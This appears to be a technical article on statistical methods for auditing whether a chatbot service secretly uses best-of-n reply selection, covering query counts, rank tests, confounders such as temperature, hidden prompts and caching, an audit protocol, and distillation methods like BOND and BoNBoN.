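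Drawing more reference replies per prompt reduces the number of live queries a test needs, but with quickly diminishing returns. The auditor draws k reference replies and counts how many score below the served reply. Without selection, every count from 0 to k is equally likely, and selection makes higher counts more likely. To detect best-of-4 selection, a test based on the average count needs about 31 live queries at k = 1, 20 at k = 2, 14 at k = 4 and 11 at k = 10. Live and reference replies together total about 60 at k = 1 or 2 and about 120 at k = 10. If reference replies cost as much as live ones, the auditor should therefore draw only one or two per prompt, but ten is a better choice if the live service limits queries or might notice the audit.

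For weaker signals, such as selection in a small part of the traffic, the same test needs about 1 + 2/k times as many queries as it would with exact ranks. That is three times as many at k = 1 and 1.2 times as many at k = 10.

The auditor can also send one prompt many times and compare all the served replies with one shared pool of reference replies. Magnani and colleagues show that, for weak signals, the efficiency of this design equals the pool's share of all the replies. With equal numbers of served and reference replies, the auditor needs twice as many served replies as with a perfectly known reference distribution. A design with one reference reply per prompt needs three times as many, but the result for the shared pool holds for only one prompt.

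A shared pool also makes the estimated ranks dependent on one another, because if the pool happens to contain unusually poor replies, every served reply looks good. Magnani and colleagues correct a closely related sum of logarithms by multiplying its spread by √(1 + m/k), where k is now the size of the pool. When m = k, the factor is 1.41, and an auditor who aimed for a 1% false positive rate without the correction would get about 5%. The auditor can avoid the problem with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "served" and "reference" and checks how often the shuffled data look as extreme as the real data.

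### Estimating how much selection favours a reply

Samples can also tell an auditor how much more likely selection would make a particular reply. If a single draw scores below the reply with probability a and no higher than it with probability b, selection multiplies the reply's probability by

q/p = (b^n − a^n) / (b − a)

Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the formula's value without bias from k reference replies. They take every possible group of n − 1 reference replies, find the share of groups in which the given reply would win, and multiply that share by n. Estimating a and b from the k replies and putting them into the formula would give a result that is too high on average, because raising a noisy estimate to a power inflates it.

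Suppose n = 4, the pool has ten replies, and the given reply outscores eight of them. There are 120 ways to choose three replies from the pool, and in 56 of them all three come from the eight lower-scoring replies. The estimate is 4 × 56/120, or 1.87. The simple formula, with a rank of 0.8, gives 4 × 0.8³, or 2.05.

The estimator needs at least n − 1 reference replies. With exactly that many, it is right on average but very noisy. At n = 4 and k = 3 there is only one group of rivals, so without ties the estimate is 4 if the reply beats all three and 0 if it doesn't. A larger pool reduces the noise. In a simulation with n = 256, Schweisthal and colleagues found that a pool of 256 replies per prompt made the variance of their final result 34% higher than exact ratios would have, while a pool of 4,096 made it 2% higher.

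The method was developed to help operators choose n. It uses the ratios to weight a log of ordinary replies so that they represent selected ones, which lets an operator predict how well best-of-n selection would work before switching it on. An auditor with the score could use the same weights to predict how often any visible trait should appear at n = 2, 4 or 8, and then compare the predictions with the live service.

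Such predictions become unreliable at large n, because only a few top-ranked replies carry any weight. On 3,973 school mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell to about 25 at n = 256. In theory, if there are no ties, the effective sample size is (2n − 1)/n² of the full sample, or 31 problems in this case. That fraction is 44% at n = 4 and 12% at n = 16, so the problem is minor for the values of n that an operator would be likely to use in a chatbot.

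The method's main 95% confidence intervals can also be unreliable at large n. At n = 256, they contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of runs. A simpler version, which used only the weights and the logged outcomes, gave intervals that contained the true value in 92% to 95% of runs but were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

An auditor shouldn't multiply these estimated ratios together as if they were exact, because a single estimate of 0 would make the product 0 and lead the auditor to wrongly clear the service. One low rank, by contrast, barely changes an average of ranks.

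### A substitute score

An outside auditor rarely has the operator's reward model, but might instead use a public one or a guess such as "longer and warmer replies score higher". How well this works depends on the correlation ρ between the substitute score and the real one.

A simple model assumes that, among replies to one prompt, the two scores follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The best of four draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Selection therefore raises the average substitute score by only 1.03ρ standard deviations. Detecting a shift of d standard deviations takes about (2.33 + 1.28)²/d², or 13/d², queries, so the auditor needs

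m ≈ 12.3/ρ²

This gives about 12 queries at ρ = 1, 137 at ρ = 0.3 and 1,230 at ρ = 0.1. (The exact test needs only nine at ρ = 1, mainly because the formula ignores the fact that selection also narrows the spread of scores.)

Under this model, when the correlation is 0.3, the substitute and the real score rank two random replies in the same order only 60% of the time. This rate is 53% at ρ = 0.1 and 86% at ρ = 0.9.

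The correlation has to hold among replies to the same prompt. Two scores might correlate strongly across a mixed set of conversations because both are high for recipes and low for tax questions, yet each might rank a different one of four recipes first. Such a substitute score would be nearly useless, because the reranker only compares replies to one prompt.

A visible trait is a crude substitute score with two values. In the earlier example, best-of-4 selection raised the share of replies that end in a question from 20% to 26%. A coin test with p = 0.20 and q = 0.26 needs about 620 queries. Even if selection raised the share to its upper limit of 30%, the test would need about 230. Both query counts assume that the auditor knows the 20% baseline precisely.

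### Selection in only part of the traffic

An operator may use selection for only a share λ of replies, perhaps to save money or as an experiment. The average shift in the ranks is then λ times as large, and the number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/λ². With the real score, exact ranks and n = 4, the auditor needs about 44 queries at λ = 50%, 270 at 20% and 1,050 at 10%.

These counts require a different test. Magnani and colleagues describe the most powerful rank tests for small λ, which originate in work by Lehmann and, later, Shiraishi. For n = 2, the best test uses the average rank. For n = 4, it uses essentially the average of u³, which gives more weight to the top of the range. At λ = 10%, a test based on the average rank would need about 1,220 queries. The sum of logarithms would need about 2,280, even though it is the best test when the operator selects every reply. The logarithm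 gives great weight to low ranks, whose absence is strong evidence of full selection. When 90% of replies are single draws, low ranks are common and mostly add noise.

The 1/λ² rule assumes that each query has its own independent chance of selection. But companies often run experiments by account, so that one user always gets selected replies and another never does. If an auditor's only account never gets them, more queries won't help. An auditor with many accounts, however, can need fewer queries than the rule gives. If 10% of accounts get best-of-4 replies, sending 15 queries from each of 25 accounts gives about a 90% chance of detection, even after correcting for running 25 tests, and takes 375 queries instead of 1,050.

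### Trying many scores

An auditor who doesn't know the score can test several candidate scores on the same replies, but without a correction this raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, produce at least one false alarm in 18% of audits. In an analysis of particle-collision data, Magnani and colleagues found that picking whichever scoring method and test looked best pushed false alarms above the intended rate.

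The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false positive rate by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, the auditor tests each at 0.05% instead of 1%. If one of them is the real score, the auditor needs 14 queries instead of nine for n = 4, about 1.6 times as many. With 1,000 candidates, the auditor needs only about 2.4 times as many queries.

Trying more scores is therefore usually worthwhile. Raising the best available correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the number of queries to a quarter, which more than offsets the extra queries needed to correct for testing 20 candidates or even 1,000. The auditor should choose all the scores before looking at the results, since the correction only covers the scores included in its count.

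Magnani and colleagues instead split the reference data into two parts. They choose a score and a test using the first part and an unlabelled mixture of the second part and the test points. Since the choice can't depend on which points in the mixture came from which source, the final test keeps its intended false positive rate.

The effects of these handicaps multiply. If the best substitute has a correlation of 0.3 and the operator applies selection to only 20% of replies, detecting best-of-4 selection takes about 3,400 queries. With only one reference reply per prompt, it takes more than 10,000.

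### No score at all

An auditor might hope to skip the score and simply test whether the served replies and the reference replies come from the same distribution. Computer scientists call this closeness testing. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, found how many samples it takes, up to a constant factor:

the larger of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and N^(1/2)/ε²

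Here N is the number of possible replies, and ε is the distance between the distributions, the sum of |p − q| over all replies, which ranges from 0 to 2. For best-of-n selection without ties, ε is 0.5 at n = 2 and 0.94 at n = 4, so the distributions are far apart and the difficulty comes from the size of N.

The test that Chan and colleagues propose makes the reason clear. For each distinct reply, it takes the number of times X that the reply appears in one sample and the number of times Y that it appears in the other, and computes

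[(X − Y)² − X − Y] / (X + Y)

The test then adds up the results and reports a difference if the total is large. A reply that appears only once in all the data contributes (1 − 1)/1 = 0. Two copies in the same sample contribute 1, and one copy in each sample contributes −1. Only repeated replies affect the total, and long replies almost never repeat, so an auditor could collect thousands of different paragraphs and get a total of exactly zero.

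With a million possible replies and n = 4, the formula gives roughly 11,000 samples for a success rate of only two in three. That figure leaves out the unknown constant. If replies are 100 words long, with just two plausible choices at each word, there are about 10^30 possible replies and the formula gives about 10^20 samples.

No general-purpose test can avoid this. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) presents a theorem by Valiant that any test whose sample size grows more slowly than N^(2/3) will fail on some pair of distributions at distance 1, which is about the distance that best-of-4 selection produces. Many other pairs are easier to distinguish. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a test that adapts to how evenly the probability is spread. When no reply is especially likely, it needs only about N^(1/2)/ε² samples, ignoring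 logarithmic factors. For the 100-word reply, that is still about 10^15 samples.

Extra reference replies don't solve the problem either. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) treats testing with samples of unequal size as a middle case between comparing two unknown distributions and comparing an unknown distribution with one the tester knows exactly. Even if the auditor knew that the reference model gave every reply the same probability, the test would still need about N^(1/2)/ε² samples, as Chan and colleagues note.

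The score avoids all this by letting the auditor replace each reply with its rank. The test then involves only one number between 0 and 1, and N no longer matters.

The bounds for unknown distributions also overstate how many queries real text requires, because they treat replies as unrelated labels. Real replies share features such as length, tone and closing questions, and a score probably depends on such features. An auditor can train a classifier on half of the data to tell served replies from reference replies, then use its output as a substitute score on the other half. Magnani and colleagues note that a classifier can in principle approximate the best possible score. How closely it does so with a few hundred replies depends on how simple the operator's preferences are, so the number of queries needed again depends on ρ.

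### Query counts for each case

All counts are for a 1% false positive rate and 90% power, except in the last two rows, which give only orders of magnitude. Where the table doesn't mention reference replies, the auditor knows the reference distribution exactly.

| What the auditor has | Queries at n = 2 | Queries at n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real score | 30 | 9 |
| Real score, ten reference replies per prompt | 42 | 11 |
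| Real score, one reference reply per prompt | 112 | 31 |
| 20 candidate scores, one of them real | 49 | 14 |
| Real score, 50% of replies selected | 150 | 44 |
| Real score, 20% of replies selected | 970 | 270 |
| Real score, 10% of replies selected | 3,900 | 1,050 |
| Substitute score, ρ = 0.3 | 450 | 137 |
| Substitute score, ρ = 0.1 | 4,090 | 1,230 |
| One visible trait (20% of single draws, up to 30% with selection) | 1,950 | 620 |
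| No score, a million possible replies | tens of thousands | about ten thousand |
| No score, 100-word replies | at least 10^15 | at least 10^15 |

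## Temperature, hidden prompts and other causes of the same signs

The query counts above are the number needed to distinguish served replies from single draws of the reference model. The same tests would also raise an alarm if the operator had lowered the temperature, added an instruction or updated the model since the auditor last checked. To attribute the alarm to best-of-n selection, the auditor has to rule out these other causes, which often takes more queries than raising the alarm did. The worked examples below use the same 1% false positive rate and 90% power.

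### Temperature on one-word answers

Temperature T changes the odds between two possible next words by raising them to the power 1/T, so it can't reverse which word is more likely. If a model answers "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time, "no" remains more likely at every temperature, though an extremely high one makes the two almost equally likely. In the earlier example, best-of-4 selection with a score that favours "yes" raised it from 20% to 59%, a reversal that temperature alone can't cause.

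This order-reversal check can take many queries. An auditor needs about 16 to notice that "yes" has risen from 20% to 59%, but about 390 to show that its true share is above half. The check takes fewer queries if the reference model gives the rarer answer 30% of the time. Best-of-4 selection can raise that share to 76%, and about 43 queries are then enough to show that it is above half. An answer that starts below 16% can't overtake a single rival at n = 4, and at n = 2 the limit is 29%.

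*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) uses the same reasoning to compare a model before and after it trained on its own answers. The paper compares the two versions' probabilities for every possible next word in 240 identical contexts. The most likely word changed by a clear margin in seven of them. These reversals show that training did more than rescale the temperature. But they occurred in only 3% of the contexts, so an auditor who tries a few questions and finds no reversal has learned little. A reversal also doesn't prove selection, since training caused these.

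The check doesn't help when the score favours the more common answer. Best-of-4 selection then raises the probability of "no" from 80% to 1 − 0.2^4, or 99.84%. Temperature gives the same result when 4^(1/T) equals 0.9984/0.0016, or 624, so T ≈ 0.22. With only two options, some temperature can produce any increase in the more common answer exactly, so more queries of this kind can't distinguish the two causes.

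A third option helps tell selection from temperature. If we plot the new log-probabilities of the options against the old ones, temperature always gives a straight line with slope 1/T, while selection generally bends the line. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, fit such a line over the 200 most likely next words to measure how much training has sharpened a model. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the score ranks them in that order. Best-of-2 selection changes them to 75%, 21% and 4%. A temperature of about 0.40 gives the same ratio between the first two answers but leaves the third at 7.4%. Telling 4% from 7.4% takes about 650 queries, and more if the auditor also has to estimate the temperature.

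Operators often combine temperature with top-k or top-p sampling, which drop the least likely words and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) proves that these methods share a property with temperature called slope preservation, which means that the remaining words' log-probabilities fall on a straight line when plotted against their original values. The remaining words also keep their order, so the order-reversal check still works. But if an answer disappears completely, the cause could be a cut-off, a very low temperature or heavy selection.

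### Why order can change in longer replies

The order-reversal check is reliable only when the answer is a single token, the unit of text a model picks at each step, because temperature acts on each step separately, regardless of what comes later. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole replies, though people often confuse the two.

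Here is a small example adapted from theirs. A model opens with "Sorry" 40% of the time and always finishes in the same way. It opens with "Sure" 60% of the time and picks one of two endings with equal probability. The three complete replies have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, so the "Sorry" reply is the most common. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 changes the odds between the openings to 0.16 to 0.36 and leaves the endings even. Each "Sure" reply rises to 35%, while the "Sorry" reply falls to 31% and becomes the least common.

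*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls this word-by-word method "myopic" and notes that even a temperature near zero may not produce the most likely complete reply. In the example, it would never produce "Sorry". According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the two kinds of sharpening are identical on the last token, so they can't differ on a one-token reply.

Many chatbots write hidden reasoning before they answer, and this breaks the check even when the visible answer is one word. Suppose the model picks one of three lines of reasoning with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first leads to "yes" and the other two to "no", so the user sees "yes" 40% of the time. If a single word decides which line the model takes, a temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of "yes" to 61%. An auditor should turn reasoning off or use the reference model to find out how temperature affects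 the answers to each question.

Long replies can help distinguish temperature from selection, because a low temperature sharpens every choice in a reply, while selection only picks among n complete replies. Suppose the auditor asks for twenty unrelated yes-or-no choices in one reply, and the reference model picks the more common option 80% of the time in each. A temperature of 0.22 raises that to 99.8% in all twenty positions. Under best-of-4 selection, even a score that counts the more common options raises their share only to about 89%. If a choice shifts as much when asked alone as it does among the twenty, temperature is the more likely cause. Real models don't make the choices in a list independently, so the auditor should get the expected numbers by running the reference model at several temperatures and with simulated selection. A system that selects after every few words could also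 produce the same results as a low temperature in this test.

### Selection by agreement

Some systems select replies without a reward model, by picking the candidate that agrees most with the others. For questions with short answers this is majority voting. If the model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and the system takes the majority of three draws, it serves A with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

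A temperature of 0.66 would have the same effect as voting. Best-of-3 selection with a fixed score that favoured A would have raised A's share to 93.6%. Voting has a much weaker effect, so an auditor needs about 1,300 queries to detect it.

The straight-line check hardly helps either. If a chatbot gives three possible answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a majority vote over three samples, with ties broken at random, changes these to 56.0%, 27.6% and 16.4%. A temperature of about 0.75 changes them to 55.6%, 28.1% and 16.3%. So on short answers, an auditor has almost no chance of telling a vote of three from a slightly lower temperature.

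Longer replies rarely match exactly, so a system has to measure agreement by similarity. In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) score each candidate by the average number of different words it shares with each of the others. They don't correct for length, because they want to discourage repetitive text. This score should favour replies that use more different words, which are usually longer. Lowering the temperature has no built-in bias towards longer replies, so replies that become both more typical and longer would suggest agreement scoring of this kind.

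Agreement scoring also takes less compute than it appears to. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that starts n replies and waits until all of them differ. It then compares the model's internal states over about 20 more tokens and finishes only the reply closest to the others. This cut the extra memory by more than 90% and the response time by about half, compared with finishing every candidate. An auditor who tests many public reward models on such a service may find that none of them correlates well with the choice, since a reply's score depends on the other candidates sampled with it.

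### Hidden prompts

Instructions matter more than temperature for many choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to choose between two countries at a time, from a set of 15, on six traits and in five contexts, such as a vlog. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to values between 0 and 0.8 moved a country's rank by at most 0.54 places on average. At any one temperature, no more than 3 of 30 comparisons changed significantly, about what chance would produce. Changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons.

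A hidden prompt and selection can both reverse the order of two answers, so the auditor has to look at the whole distribution of scores. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, best-of-4 selection raises the average by 1.03 standard deviations and narrows the spread to 0.70 of its original width. An instruction to be warm might raise the average by the same amount without changing the spread. An auditor using the operator's score needs about 12 queries to detect the higher average and about 60 to detect the narrower spread.

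An unchanged spread in the replies is good evidence against best-of-n selection, but a narrower spread is only weak evidence for it, because a hidden prompt may also narrow the spread. For example, a hidden prompt that says "Open with a compliment and end with a question" would probably make replies more alike as well as warmer in tone.

Another check uses the limit on how common selection can make an outcome. At n = 4, selection can raise the share of replies that would be in the reference model's top 1% to at most 3.9%. A hidden prompt that shifts the whole bell curve up by 1.03 standard deviations raises that share to 9.7%. Telling these apart takes about 205 live queries, plus at least 99 reference replies per prompt to find where the top 1% begins. But if the hidden prompt also narrows the standard deviation to 0.70 of its original value, the share is about 3.2%, which selection could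 easily produce. An auditor who sees only one score would then struggle to tell the hidden prompt from selection.

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to help the owner of a hidden prompt find out whether someone else's chatbot is running a stolen copy. The owner sends the same questions to both chatbots, collects three replies to each question from each chatbot, and converts the replies into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For each question, the owner then checks whether the suspect's replies are closer to the original's than replies written under an unrelated prompt are.

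The experiment covered four model families, eight question sets and 288,000 responses. On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in how similar the replies were, but this ranged from 1.7% on general-knowledge questions to 42.9% on school mathematics. The paper measures success by the chance that a question put to a copy gives a larger gap than one put to an unrelated prompt, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance was 0.876 when both services ran the same model and 0.725 when they ran different ones. The method did no better than guessing in 11 of 128 combinations, though a data-loading error accounts for five of these. A single sentence asking for a formal tone lowered the score on one short-answer task from 0.978 to 0.547.

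The paper's decision rule needs correcting before an auditor could use it. The rule is to flag a service as a copy when more than half of 25 questions show a positive gap, and Chen and colleagues calculate that this catches copies more than 99.9% of the time. But an unrelated prompt should give a positive gap on about half of the questions, so the rule would also flag about half of the services with unrelated prompts. Requiring at least 19 positive gaps out of 25 would bring the false positive rate below 1%. At the paper's average success rate of 78.6% per question, that would catch about 72% of copies, assuming the questions are independent.

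The method can only confirm a prompt that the auditor has already guessed. An auditor looking for selection could write a dozen plausible hidden prompts, run each on the reference model, and check whether any reproduces the served replies better than simulated best-of-n selection does. If one does, the case for selection is much weaker, but if none does, the replies may still come from a hidden prompt that the auditor didn't try.

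A more direct check is to compare token counts. Many APIs report how many input tokens each request used, and a surplus over what the auditor sent suggests that the operator has added text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, in which 44% deviated from the count that the model's official template gives. Nine had a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens, but in five of those the surplus was a single token, which is hardly enough for an instruction. Selection leaves the input count unchanged, so this check distinguishes a hidden prompt from selection well. However, it works only if the service reports the count honestly and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is public, and the usual chat window doesn't show a count at all.

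Wang and colleagues also measured how easily a hidden prompt causes false alarms in tests of whether a service runs the model it advertises. They kept the weights of five models fixed and tried three hidden prompts on each: a single space, a short standard sentence and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. A test that compares texts character by character raised false alarms in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues did so in 8. A single space was enough to set off the character test on three of the five models. An auditor whose reference model lacks the live service's hidden prompt should therefore expect an alarm whether or not the operator selects replies.

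### Prompts that differ from one another

Auditors usually vary their prompts, which can hide selection or imitate it if they pool raw scores. If the standard deviation of average scores across prompts is twice the standard deviation of scores within a prompt, the total variance is 1² + 2² = 5 times the within-prompt variance. Selection still shifts scores by the same amount, so the pooled test needs five times as many queries, about 61 instead of 12 for best-of-4.

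False alarms caused by a different mix of prompts are a bigger danger. Suppose half of the reference prompts are about recipes and half about tax, and recipe replies score four standard deviations higher. If the served sample happens to contain 60% recipes, its average rises by 0.4 standard deviations without any selection, which is about 70% of the effect of best-of-2 selection. Ranking each served reply among reference replies to the same prompt removes both problems. A permutation test should also shuffle labels only within each prompt, as the test by Wang and colleagues does.

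Large differences between prompts are common in practice. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues logged a training run in which a model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics question and a checker marked them right or wrong. In 39% of cases, all 16 answers got the same mark. If every question had been equally hard, this would have happened less than 2% of the time. Selection based on these marks could not have favored any answer to those questions, so an auditor should drop prompts where the reference replies all get the same score.

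The wording of a prompt also changes how varied the replies are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, 50 times each. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery raised one measure of variety within a model by 66%. An auditor who rewords prompts between the reference run and the live run could easily mistake the resulting change in variety for an effect of the service.

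### Variety lost in training

Ordinary chatbots repeat themselves a great deal, so repetition alone doesn't show that something is filtering a chatbot's replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended queries to more than 70 models and found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models often gave strikingly similar replies.

How much repetition this amounts to depends on the baseline. The paper treated a similarity above 0.8 between two replies as a sign of convergence, and used replies to unrelated prompts, which score around 0.11, as its baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies to the same prompt have a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original paper's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first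 appeared. Likewise, the only fair baseline for an audit for selection is single draws on the same prompts.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The two finished chat versions kept 38% and 34% of the variety of the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. The effective number of different replies fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

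Most of the lost variety in one version came from training on example answers by two other models, which uses no score. Versions that skipped the examples and trained directly on a score kept 93% of the variety. Low variety is therefore poor evidence that anyone is optimising a score. For comparison, if all replies are equally likely, best-of-4 selection cuts their effective number to 44% of the original. These measures differ slightly, but an auditor who used the base model as a reference could clearly mistake normal training for selection.

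Vocabulary can also be a misleading measure of variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished models' word-level variety stayed level or even rose while their variety in meaning fell.

### Caching, accounts and updates

A cache stores a reply and serves it again when someone sends the same prompt. This can make a service's replies look heavily selected, because the auditor counts one draw many times. If all nine replies in the nine-query test with exact ranks are copies of one cached reply, the test raises an alarm whenever that reply's rank is above 0.68, so the false positive rate is 32% instead of 1%.

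Exact repeats of a long reply are the obvious sign of caching. Sending each prompt only once avoids most of the problem, but some caches also match similar prompts, so small changes in wording may not be enough to get a new reply.

If a chatbot personalises its replies, an auditor's earlier messages can affect later results. A chatbot with memory might give warmer replies after fifty messages about loneliness, and the auditor could mistake this for evidence that replies are selected using an engagement score. The hidden prompt can also include the user's location, language and name. Using fresh accounts with memory turned off, and starting a new conversation for every query, removes most of these effects.

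The per-account experiments mentioned earlier (A/B tests) can also vary the model, prompt or temperature. Testing a friendlier prompt on one account in ten looks much like applying selection to one in ten. Comparing accounts shows that a difference exists but not what causes it. The auditor should at least treat accounts, not queries, as the independent units, because a thousand replies from two accounts are only two observations of what the company does to accounts.

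Silent updates matter most when the auditor collects the reference replies first and the served replies weeks later. Even the same model can fail a test if its weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Wang and colleagues tested 8-bit and 4-bit copies of two models, and two text-based tests accepted both 8-bit copies but rejected both 4-bit copies. An operator who compresses a model to save money could therefore trigger an alarm without changing how the service chooses replies.

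### An audit that holds these causes fixed

The best way to rule out these other causes is for the operator to provide a switch that sets n to 1 and leaves the weights, hidden prompt, temperature and reasoning settings unchanged. Without this switch, the auditor has to get those settings from the operator or estimate them.

1. Pick about 300 varied prompts and drop any for which trial replies from the reference model are nearly identical or always tie. Fix the scores and the threshold before looking at any served replies.
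2. For each prompt, collect one served reply and two reference replies within the same few minutes. Randomise the order, start a new conversation each time, turn memory off, and spread the prompts over many new accounts.
3. Rank each served reply among the reference replies to the same prompt, and shuffle labels only within prompts. With 300 prompts, this detects best-of-4 selection about 90% of the time even if the auditor's score has a correlation of only 0.3 with the real one.
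4. Run a dummy audit in which some of the reference replies play the part of served replies. If it raises an alarm, something other than the service is wrong, such as the timing or the shuffling.
5. After a real alarm, test for temperature. Ask one-token questions whose rarer answer has a share of 30% to 40% in the reference model, and ask for lists of twenty unrelated choices.
6. Test for a different hidden prompt. Compare input token counts where the API reports them, measure the spread of scores, and check whether the reference model's top 1% appears more often than selection allows.
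7. Repeat the comparison some weeks later with new prompts and accounts. A difference that vanishes was probably an update or an A/B test, although the operator may also have switched selection off.

Steps 5 and 6 are essential if the auditor built the reference model from published weights, because one sentence missing from the auditor's version of the hidden prompt could explain the whole result. If the operator provides the switch and it works as described, these steps mostly check the operator's honesty.

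## Why replies alone cannot separate selection from training

The audit above relies on reference replies, which come from a switch the operator provides or from published weights. An auditor without outside information about the reference model can't tell selection from training, however many replies they collect, because any set of replies could be single draws from one model or the winners of best-of-n selection from another.

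### The proof

Fix a prompt, a score and a value of n. Put the possible replies in order of score, and let F(y) be the chance that a served reply scores no higher than reply y. This is the cumulative distribution of the served replies. Now take its n-th root:

G(y) = F(y)^(1/n)

F rises from 0 to 1 along the list, so G does too, which makes G the cumulative distribution of some possible model. If an operator draws n candidates from that model, the chance that all of them score no higher than y is G(y)^n, which equals F(y). Best-of-n selection from this model therefore serves exactly the replies that the auditor sees. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the same rule in the usual direction, from single draws to the best of n, and the proof only runs it backwards. (If several replies share a score, the model keeps their relative odds as served, and the operator breaks ties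 at random.)

A chatbot that answers "yes" to a question 59% of the time could be a model that answers "yes" on 59% of single draws. It could also be a model that answers "yes" on 20% of draws, with best-of-4 selection by a score that favours "yes", or one that answers "yes" on 88% of draws, with best-of-4 selection by a score that favours "no". All three systems give the same answers at the same rates.

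Clever prompts don't help, because the argument applies to each prompt separately. Long conversations don't help either, since everything said so far counts as part of the prompt. Even scoring the replies with the operator's reward model isn't enough, because a well-trained model's replies would also score well without selection.

The model that the proof constructs becomes less believable as n grows. At n = 4, half of its replies would come from the lowest-scoring 6.25% (0.5^4) of what the service sends, which makes it only a somewhat worse model. At n = 100, half of its replies would be texts that the service practically never sends, and an auditor could reasonably doubt that anyone would build a product on such a model. But this doubt rests on outside knowledge of what models are like. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a real neural network could compute the required probabilities.

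Knowing one fact about the reference model's structure can sometimes be enough to detect selection from replies alone. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, describe an imaginary model that writes two symbols independently, each being 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Best-of-2 selection with a score that favours 0 raises the share of 0 in each position to 33.4%. If the positions were still independent, both would be 0 in 11.2% of replies, but the true figure is 7.8%. An auditor who knew that the reference model chose its symbols independently could detect selection from this gap. Words in real replies depend on one another in ways that an outsider doesn't know, so this method doesn't work on chatbots.

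### Models trained to imitate selection

The proof matters in practice partly because developers deliberately build models whose single draws look like selected replies, so that they don't have to generate the extra candidates. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) mentions several projects that train a model to match the best-of-n distribution with one draw. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the output of a system that uses more compute.

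Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, start from the exact probability of each reply under best-of-n selection and train a model towards it. They estimate the rank of each new reply by comparing its score with those of a few replies from the original model. The training has two parts:

- Imitation: the model learns to write the winners of real best-of-n draws. This covers the full range of winning replies, but can leave the model's output too spread out.
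- Reward: the model gets the logarithm of the rank of each reply it writes. This concentrates the model on replies that selection would favour, but can make its output too narrow.

In a summarisation test with n = 8, an equal mix of the two did well on both directions of KL divergence from the best-of-8 distribution.

With a large n, this training takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to errors in the ranks. The practical version of the method imitates only best-of-2 selection, from a copy of the model that is updated slowly during training. Best-of-2 selection from a best-of-2 distribution is the same as best-of-4 selection from the original, so repeated rounds imitate selection with a larger and larger n. Google DeepMind used this version to train several open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. A single reply from one of these models resembles a selected reply from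 an earlier model.

Because of the same doubling rule, an auditor whose only reference is the earlier model cannot tell how much of the effect comes from selection and how much from training. If the served replies look like best-of-4 selection from that model, three procedures could have given the same ranks. The operator may be selecting from four candidates from the earlier model, serving single draws from a model trained to imitate best-of-4 selection, or picking the better of two draws from a model trained to imitate best-of-2 selection.

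BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, also uses the losing replies. It draws up to eight replies per prompt, makes the best one more likely, and widens the gap between the best and the worst by an amount that theory prescribes. On average, selection should raise the log of their probability ratio by

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is about 18 at n = 8. Gui and colleagues tested the method on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public reward model as the judge. In dialogue, the trained model beat the original in about 85% of comparisons. Perfect imitation of best-of-8 selection would have won 8 out of 9, or 89%. Training on the winners alone brought only a marginal improvement.

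The shortfall would not show that the model had been trained. An auditor with the original model and the score would measure a win rate of 85%, and best-of-8 selection applied to 90% of replies produces the same rate. A more detailed comparison of ranks might distinguish training from selection, but only if the auditor knew what training errors usually look like.

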